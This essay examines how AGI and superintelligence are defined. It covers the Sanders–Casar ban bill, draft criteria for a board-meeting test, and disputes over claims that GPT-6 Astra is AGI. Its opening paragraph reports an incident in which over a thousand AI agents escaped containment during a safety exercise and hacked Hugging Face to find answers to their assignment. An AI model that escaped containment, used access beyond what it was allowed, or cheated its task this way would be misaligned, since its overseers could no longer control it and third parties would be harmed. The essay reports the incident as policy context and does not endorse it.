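Legislators can't always wait for an easier question. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the announcement referred to a recent accident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

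Sanders and Casar changed their definition within three weeks. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains. Both versions also cover any AI capable of overthrowing the government or disempowering humanity.

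These few words would decide whether the law bans the participant imagined at the start, which does as well as a good graduate in law, finance, medicine and engineering but remembers nothing between meetings. It matches people across a broad range of tasks, so a law using the first definition would probably ban it. Under the second, the result depends on which humans the law uses for comparison, and the summaries don't specify this. The participant doesn't exceed good graduates, but it easily exceeds the median adult in all four fields.

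Switching harnesses, as the testers did to raise Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, seems to fall under the phrase "easily be modified". A developer that had to comply with the first definition would therefore need to test its model with every harness that customers might plausibly build.

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others are the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans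 and to modify the system's own functions.

Each trait added to the sponsors' list makes a yes more likely, because a system needs to show only one of them. Metaculus requires a system to meet every condition, so a longer list there makes a yes less likely. If a system had an independent 20% chance of showing each of six traits, it would have a 74% chance of showing at least one.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the ban would cover today's AI because the sponsors' own press release claims that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The argument is strong for the first trait, since any good coding assistant speeds up AI research, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the effect is already large. Read literally, "deceive humans" would cover even more systems, including every model that has passed a Turing test and the 1960s chatbot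 ELIZA, which fooled some interrogators. A court would probably read the phrase more narrowly, since nobody thinks ELIZA could lead to superintelligence.

The sponsors could reply that they partly intend to cover current systems, as their bill also pauses advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. They have a reasonable case for a low threshold too. If failing to ban a dangerous system would be 100 times as harmful as banning a harmless one, a ban makes sense whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the chance would have to be above 50%. A definition for a safety law should therefore have a much lower threshold for counting a system as AGI than one for a scientific paper, and anyone who rejects the low threshold needs to dispute the size of the harms as well as the wording.

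The penalties, however, are a reason to avoid a vague definition. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Engineers need to know whether a model will be legal before they train it, but often nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained. Whether a model could disempower humanity is even harder to establish, because nobody can safely run that test. Prosecutors would have to rely on smaller experiments and expert opinion.

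Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition. A statute can easily define its own terms, but measuring them remains difficult. According to RedState's *Sanders' Gift to Beijing* (2026), Gary Marcus called a permanent American ban on all research into superhuman AI "too broad" but found parts of the bill defensible. The Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that the sponsors deserve credit but that it prefers a more measured approach. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. It has little chance of passing in the present Congress, and Casar now also wants a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Reason points out that the current bill uses this term once and never defines it.

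The name is also unstable. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that, the day before the sponsors introduced their bill, President Trump announced that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If officials follow that instruction, American documents could use the same word for spam filters and for the systems the bill would ban.

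### Laws that avoid the comparison with people

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates general-purpose models whether or not they match humans. A model qualifies if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which includes the models behind ordinary chatbots. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough for the strictest duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can count operations before training ends, but the count measures the computation used rather than the model's ability, and a better training method can produce the same ability with far fewer operations.

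Legislators could instead collect evidence before setting a threshold. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025, whose text is on Congress.wiki, refers to AI advancing towards human-level capabilities in virtually all domains. It would set up a federal programme to test advanced systems and give Congress data for later decisions. Testing first is slower than a ban, and it would be too slow if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. But legislators would know roughly which existing systems a definition covered before they attached prison sentences to it.

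### Resolution criteria for the board-meeting test

A forecasting question about the board-meeting system could be "Will an AI system pass the board-meeting test by 31 December 2028?" The draft below is for a system that comments in writing and follows each company for a year, so it combines the reader with the continuing member. Each condition is meant to prevent a developer, or an unlucky choice of judges, from producing a "yes" that means little.

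| Condition | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|
| The developer registers one system, with its harness, before the test and doesn't update it during the year | Replacing the model in June with a better one |
| The organisers choose 20 companies the developer doesn't know about, and use board papers written after the model's training ended | Tuning the system to one board, or relying on what it has read about a famous company |
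| The system and an experienced director new to the company get the same papers, and a secretary records any other help | Letting staff pick the important pages for the machine |
| Each submits at most ten comments per meeting | Listing 300 possible problems and taking credit for the one that turns out to be real |
| An editor puts both sets into the same style, and three directors with no stake in an AI company choose the better set by majority vote | Judges who favour or punish the machine, or simply prefer fluent prose |
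| Judges check every figure against the papers, and the system may not invent more than the human directors do | Persuasive comments based on facts that don't exist |
| The system's running costs may not exceed the director's fee | Spending a fortune on computing to imitate ordinary competence |
| At the end of the year, the system must clearly outperform a fresh copy of itself that has the company's papers but none of its notes | Arriving with all its skill and learning nothing from the work |
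| The organisers publish every registered attempt and all the records | Trying repeatedly and announcing only the success |

The criteria also need a pass mark. The earlier standard of 15 wins in 20 comparisons is too strict for a definition that requires only human-level performance, because a system as good as the director would almost always fail. Ten meetings at each of 20 companies would give 200 comparisons, and the pass mark could be 90 wins. If the comparisons are independent, a system as good as the director would then pass about 93% of the time, and a system with a 40% chance of winning each comparison would pass about 9% of the time.

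The last condition matters because, with that 9% chance of passing on each attempt, a developer who secretly entered the weaker system ten times would have about a 59% chance of at least one pass.

The date of a yes also needs a rule. Metaculus backdates it to the first public description of the winning system, which suits a question about when an ability first existed. For the board test, the date of the final comparison is better, because nobody could know before then whether the system would learn. If any companies go bankrupt during the year, the organisers should replace them from a list drawn up in advance. Otherwise, they could be tempted to drop companies where the system was doing badly.

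Even with this drafting, the judges have some discretion. They have to decide what "clearly outperform" means unless the organisers choose a margin beforehand, and they may disagree about which comments are better. A panel reduces error but doesn't remove it. If each judge independently picks the truly better set 80% of the time, a majority of three picks it about 90% of the time. Testing the participant would be harder because it has to speak in the room, where everyone can tell it is a machine, and the directors' ratings would partly reflect how they feel about having a machine in the meeting.

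## The claims that AGI has arrived, and the replies

Public claims that AGI already exists often come without any test that could prove them wrong. Readers have to work out which definition the speaker has in mind before they can judge the evidence.

### Sparks, agents and a comment in *Nature*

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on an early version of GPT-4. They borrowed their definition from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, which described intelligence as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. To test GPT-4 for this ability, they gave it odd tasks it was unlikely to have seen before, such as drawing a unicorn by writing code for a typesetting program and finding a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop,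 a bottle and a nail. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be called an early but incomplete AGI.

The best reply is that the researchers' own definition includes learning from experience, which they acknowledged GPT-4 couldn't do. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the tests, because OpenAI never released that version of the model. Aguilera Briones observes that people largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. Microsoft's interest was mixed, because it had invested billions in OpenAI but its licence didn't cover AGI. Elon Musk quoted the report in his first complaint to argue that GPT-4 was outside the licence.

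In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia published an essay that defined AGI as the ability to figure things out. It cited agents that work towards a goal for a long time and correct their own mistakes, such as one that abandons false leads while searching for a suitable recruit. The essay fairly describes what had changed since 2023, but its definition has no threshold, because a crow that bends a wire to reach food has also figured something out. Aguilera Briones writes that a definition that "cannot be failed cannot be passed", and it is hard to think of a useful agent that would fail Sequoia's. The firm has invested in OpenAI, so it gains if other investors believe the essay.

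The most careful of these claims appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work on philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science at UC San Diego, argued that language models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test described earlier.) Their definition requires enough breadth and depth of ability. It doesn't require perfection, a body or a humanlike way of thinking, since no person is good at everything and an intelligent alien might think differently. Their evidence includes the Turing test results and expert-level work in mathematics and science.

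They are right that many popular objections to AI would also disqualify people. But their case depends on how much is "enough", and it is harder to make for the participant imagined at the start, which matches good graduates in four fields but remembers nothing from one meeting to the next. A person with those achievements could almost certainly also learn a new job, but a machine's achievements don't show that it could, however many there are, if each one fits into a single session.

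### Does good performance show understanding?

In reply to the *Nature* comment, Edward Feser, a philosopher who has long argued that running a program isn't thinking, objected that imitating intelligence isn't the same as having it. The best-known argument of this kind is John Searle's, from 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those that come in. His answers convince people outside that he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. In a boardroom version, a clerk who can't read accounts might produce excellent comments on them by following an enormous rulebook.

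The usual answer is that people judge each other's intelligence by behaviour too, because nobody can look inside a colleague's mind. This isn't quite enough, since people also know that their colleagues have brains like their own, which gives them a reason to trust a colleague's behaviour that doesn't apply to a machine's.

"It doesn't understand" can mean two things. It may be a prediction that the system will fail when circumstances change, which would be a gap in performance that existing tests missed. For example, a system might have learned only to warn the board when debt rises above four times profit, a common limit in loan agreements. If this company's agreement sets the limit at three, the warning would come too late. Testers can check for failures like this, and Claude Opus 5's trouble with a game that combined rules in an unusual way may be one.

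Saying that a system doesn't understand may instead mean that something is missing even if the system never fails. Searle and Feser mostly mean this. The missing part could matter a great deal for whether a machine has experiences or deserves moral concern, but it makes no difference to the definitions covered so far, which all concern what a system can do or how efficiently it learns. Gubrud's original definition didn't require consciousness either. Someone who thinks AGI must understand in this deeper sense is proposing another definition, and no board could tell from a system's comments whether the system met that definition.

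### A billion dollars, but not forever

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved, because Fridman hadn't said the company had to last. An agent might create a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, he said, and the company could then go out of business.

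Huang accepted a demanding test and then proposed an easy way to pass it. His example was hypothetical, since no agent had built such a company. Even a real success might be weak evidence of intelligence. If a million agents each launched an app with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a craze, the chance of at least one hit would be about 63%, and a hit would not show that the agent behind it was a gifted manager. Fridman's words "grow and run" suggest years of hiring, budgeting and dealing with competitors, which is the work that a board oversees.

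Huang recognised the difference himself, saying that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. So he seems to have agreed with many sceptics about what agents could do, but used a more generous definition of AGI. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he later called the AGI milestone senseless.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

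Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard, however, found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials. According to Alberto, Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days before the briefing.

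It is unclear which definition Brockman was using. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he relied on the Charter's version, "systems generally smarter than humans". That phrase comes from a later OpenAI post, while the Charter's definition is about outperforming people at most economically valuable work. AGI Society concludes that he specified no definition. "Generally smarter than humans" is of little help anyway, because it doesn't specify which humans the systems must be smarter than, or at what.

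Brockman came closest to making a testable claim in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the launch. He said that one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next one) would "cross most people's AGI threshold". A survey could check this, since it is a claim about opinion. But the results would depend on whether people had only seen a demonstration or had worked with the model for a month, and they would reflect where people set their thresholds as much as what Astra can do.

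The evidence at the launch consisted mainly of benchmark scores, including the near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that OpenAI left out GDPval, its own test of valuable professional work. The omission proves little by itself, but Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval and Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models tied on the firm's overall index, and Astra did worse at reasoning across large documents, which is most of what reading a board pack requires.

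Live Science also reports that some of OpenAI's published figures changed. A draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the website said 99.9%. The reported rate of invented facts fell from 4.2% to 2.0% and then went back up. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University suspect "benchmaxxing", which means repeating a test with slightly different settings to get the highest possible score. ARC Prize ran its own tests of Astra, so the 99.9% doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. The changes are a better reason to doubt figures that only OpenAI has measured. The evidence shows a big improvement in some abilities, but it is hard to see why that would make Astra AGI if the model before it was not.

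### Huang's post and Marcus's answer

Three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived, without Brockman's caution. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. Huang gave no definition. His only figures were the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train Astra and the 400,000 that would follow. Fortune (2026) reports that he had deleted an earlier version that put the first number at 300,000. These chip counts are not evidence of AGI, because they don't measure what a model can do.

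Gary Marcus replied within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". In Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus adds that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions. He accepts that it has made important progress in areas such as programming, but sees no evidence of comparable progress more generally.

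The first half of this reply is right, since nobody can check a claim that AGI has arrived without a definition of AGI. The second half needs more support, because "conventional definitions" include the permissive end of DeepMind's levels, where even the chatbots of 2023 counted as "Emerging AGI". It is safer to say that Astra hasn't met the demanding definitions, particularly those that require lasting learning.

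### Astra against the older tests

On 10 September AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It covers the imitation game, the coffee, student and employment tests, and the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage. It also covers less familiar tests, including the Lovelace Test, which a program passes by creating something that its designers can't explain by pointing to how they built it. Another, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, measures how well an agent adapts to a series of computer-generated environments. Testers can stop it at any point and still get an estimate.

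This is a better way to examine a claim that AGI has arrived than debating one benchmark, because it shows how much is still untested. AGI Society reports that researchers haven't directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. That is reasonable for the imitation game, since a newer model can probably chat at least as convincingly, but the results from Artificial Analysis show that a newer model isn't better at everything.

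According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced that week's Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do, but not evidence that Astra can make such discoveries. Someone who claims only that AGI exists somewhere could point to the internal model instead, but they would need to show that it is broad as well as brilliant at mathematics. Outsiders can't test this because they don't have access to the model.

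Boards face the same problem when they buy software. A vendor might truthfully report that one of its models found a fraud, another passed an accountancy exam and a third spoke well in a meeting, but the board would still need to know what the product on sale can do.

### Have sceptics moved the goalposts?

Believers in AGI often complain that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. The article cites Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, who has argued that people come to see an ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the news attracted little attention.

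Hofstadter's record shows why the charge is hard to judge. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue proved him wrong, so the only sensible response was to give up chess as a test. But someone who knew only that he changed his mind after a machine won might have accused him of cheating.

The timing of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it was fair. A change is more likely to be fair if the machine that passed lacks something the test was supposed to detect, as Deep Blue obviously did, or if the critic raised the problem before any machine passed. Philosophers criticised the Turing test for decades before GPT-4.5, and ARC Prize warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score wouldn't prove AGI.

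Changing the test is unfair if the critic can't name a fault in the old one. For example, a director might say he will accept the board-meeting system as AGI when it finds the contradiction between the cash forecast and the loan agreement. The system finds it, and he then says that real directors also need a sense of humour. He might be right about directors, but he hasn't explained why his first test failed to measure what he thought it did.

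Forrester accuses Marcus of something similar. It points out that he helped to write the definition based on a well-educated adult, then turned to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence. But Marcus and Brundage published the terms of the bet in December 2024, ten months before the definition appeared, so he can't have invented the tasks to escape it. Astra also hasn't met that definition. Hendrycks and colleagues haven't published a score for Astra, and Forrester itself says that what Astra learned in ARC-AGI-3 "dies with the run". Marcus does have two standards, and the one in his bet is very high, but he hasn't abandoned either because a machine met it.

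Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. Musser argues that the field used to redraw the line between people and machines to keep them apart, whereas AI companies now try to erase it. Forrester's definition requires software that pursues goals across domains, learns new skills, collaborates and builds tools. Yet Forrester also counts the first of its four stages as AGI, and that stage only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain under close supervision. To its credit, the firm published this in August 2025, a year before Astra. Even so, an AI that needs close supervision in one domain is a strange example of general intelligence, and a decent assistant for company secretaries might meet that standard.

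People in 1995 might well have called today's models humanlike after an hour's conversation. They would have assumed, as people do with each other, that anything able to talk so well could also remember the conversation next week. Some would have changed their minds once they learned that it couldn't, and it would be harsh to call that moving the goalposts.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offers a more charitable explanation for the arguments. He compares approaching AGI to approaching a region with vague borders, such as the Alps. From 500 miles away, everyone can agree on the direction of the Alps without knowing exactly where they begin. Travellers in the foothills may disagree about whether they have arrived, even if they have the same map and none of them has changed what they mean by "Alps". In 2015 no system was close to meeting any definition of AGI, so the differences between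 the definitions hardly mattered. They matter now because some systems meet the permissive definitions but not the demanding ones.

### Facts or words?

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is merely about words by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Much of the September argument would disappear without the word "AGI". Huang and Marcus could agree that Astra writes excellent code and that a crowd of agents couldn't build Nvidia. Forrester and the sceptics could agree that Astra keeps nothing it learns after a session ends.

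People would still disagree about whether OpenAI's scores reflect ordinary use, whether success on known tests predicts success at unfamiliar work, and how soon a model will be able to learn a job. These are questions of fact that experiments can answer. They are also more useful to a board than the question about AGI, because the answers would affect what the board could safely ask a system to do.

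A third kind of disagreement is about value. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, which people can dispute indefinitely without anyone being confused. Calling a country democratic is partly praise, and the praise depends on several features, such as fair elections and equal rights, that people rank differently. Each side knows that others use the word differently and still wants the word for its own version.

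Aguilera Briones argues that intelligence has several of these properties, and predicts that more evidence about what AI can do won't by itself end the dispute over AGI. This seems right, although the fit isn't perfect. Gallie also thought rival users of such a word trace it back to a shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but one side admires its versatility, another its ability to learn from very little, and a third the work it gets done.

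People can reach practical agreements even if they never settle what a concept means. Those who will never agree on what art is can still agree on which objects are exempt from import duty, and OpenAI and Microsoft settled their contract without deciding what AGI is.

### One claim, six positions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones tested how much the verdict depends on the definition by assessing one claim from six positions. The claim was that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. It is a reconstruction of an argument that was common between 2023 and 2025, not a quotation from anyone in particular, and the evidence comes from 2024 and 2025.

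| What the position counts | Verdict on the claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Can be yes | The systems win if everyone accepts the choice of tasks |
| Paid work | Undecided | It needs evidence that machines have replaced workers |
| Levels of ability | Not yet | DeepMind rated the systems "Emerging" |
| Profile of mental abilities | No | Long-term memory and related abilities were far too weak |
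| Efficient learning | No | The best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Nothing, because AGI has no single definition | No verdict | It rejects the question |

The claim sounds stronger than it is because it takes its comparison with a well-educated adult from the ability-profile definition but drops the requirement to match that adult on every ability. The phrase "many tasks" lets the speaker choose tasks on which the machine outperforms the adult.

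The framework also rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether it leads to a usable test, requires breadth, is clear about autonomy, specifies its standard of comparison and stays stable over time. The performance definition gets one "partial" and four "lows". The definitions based on ability profiles and efficient learning do best, with three "highs" and two "partials" each. So the definition under which an AI most easily qualifies as AGI is also the vaguest. Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, and records separately who wrote each definition, who profits from it and who may change it.

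Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, gave the ratings and picked the claim, and admits this and calls for independent raters. The one check regrouped the definitions and produced the same split, but Aguilera Briones also designed the new groups. The ratings also depend on the assumption that definitions are meant to settle public disputes. Someone who wanted a definition for early warnings might accept many more false alarms and rate all the definitions differently.

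The table's "no" for efficient learning relied on a score of 24%, which is now outdated. The best systems score above 90% on the same benchmark. ARC Prize still doesn't call them AGI, so "no" may remain the right answer, but for a different reason. The "no" for ability profiles has held up better because it depends on memory.

### Intelligent at what?

*The Relativity of AGI*, from January 2026, goes further and argues that the statement "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false as it stands. The paper treats AGI as a relation, so the statement is incomplete in the same way as "Paris is north", which doesn't say what Paris is north of. To complete the claim about AGI, a speaker has to name a family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, a measure of performance and a budget for things such as computing, time and tools. By this argument, Huang's post was neither true nor false.

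The paper also argues that a small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. Suppose a system must succeed at at least 95% of tasks to qualify, and it succeeds at everything except negotiations, which make up exactly 5% of the mix. It qualifies, but it would no longer do so if negotiations rose to 6%. This problem is serious only for borderline systems. A system that succeeds at 99% of tasks would still qualify after any change that affected less than 4% of the mix.

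Another of its results is that no computer program could correctly certify, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI. Testers can still gather good evidence about one system, just as software testing is useful without a perfect method for finding faults.

The demand for a complete specification is right for a contract or a theorem but too strict for conversation, where people often leave out the comparison and still understand each other. When someone says "She is tall", for example, listeners supply the comparison group themselves. "AGI" causes trouble because different listeners supply different comparisons, and a speaker can benefit from leaving the comparison unstated.

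### Who gains from each verdict

Several of those making or judging the claim that AGI has arrived have a commercial interest in the debate. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that trained Astra. The Next Web reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and holds $99 billion of shares in its own customers. Crusoe needs lenders, and the birthplace of AGI is easier to promote to them than an ordinary data centre. OpenAI gains attention and investors from the claim. Forrester invites readers of its verdict to book a guidance session.

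Those who say no have interests too. Marcus is known for his scepticism and has bet money on his view, though the money would go to charity. ARC Prize plans a harder benchmark for 2027, which would seem less important if AGI had already arrived. Aguilera Briones points out that the same company can want both answers, since a yes helps it raise money and a no helps it avoid regulation. If Congress banned systems that match or exceed people, AI companies might soon start to emphasise what their models can't do.

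The Next Web is right that Nvidia's interest doesn't make Huang's claim false, but it does affect how strongly his word should count as evidence on its own. To take invented numbers, suppose there was a 90% chance that Huang would announce AGI if it had arrived and an 80% chance if it hadn't. Someone who thought it 50% likely that AGI had arrived should move only to about 53% after hearing him. If the chances for a neutral expert were 60% and 10%, the same listener should move to about 86%. A salesman's announcement can therefore be true but provide very little evidence, because he might well have made it anyway.

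This discount applies to bare assertions. A benchmark score measured by an independent organisation is equally reliable whoever quotes it, and Marcus's point about the missing definition doesn't depend on his financial interests. Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more attention. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, an argument that doesn't require calling Astra AGI.

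### Should people stop using the word?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of AI ability would suddenly change the world. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which everyone could observe and which immediately changed what the bomb's owners could do. A new AI model changes the economy only as companies redesign products and working habits around it, which can take decades. An announcement of AGI therefore doesn't call for any particular action by businesses or governments.

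Astra's launch partly supports them. A board that found the previous model useful on 2 September had no reason to reorganise on the 4th because of what Brockman said. Their argument is weaker where adoption is fast. AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed suggests that one kind of ability could have large effects quite soon. But this is a reason to watch for the automation of AI research, which is a narrower threshold than AGI and easier to describe.

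Brockman no longer treats AGI as something to certify. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and noted that it no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term with no penalty for using it.

The term "AGI" can still be useful without an exact boundary. "Middle-aged" is useful to a doctor even though people disagree about whether it includes 39-year-olds. AGI also has clear cases. A chess program isn't AGI, and a single system that could learn any job as quickly as a person, and do it as well, would be AGI by almost every definition. Researchers can use the term to name a shared ambition without first agreeing on a test, as Goertzel and his colleagues did when few others took the idea seriously.

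A vague word becomes a problem when a decision depends on its exact boundary. Doctors can talk about middle age without defining it, but a pension scheme has to set an exact age. Similarly, a researcher can say that a laboratory is working towards AGI and be understood, but a company that buys a board-meeting system because the vendor calls it AGI has learned very little from that label about what the system will do with its board papers.
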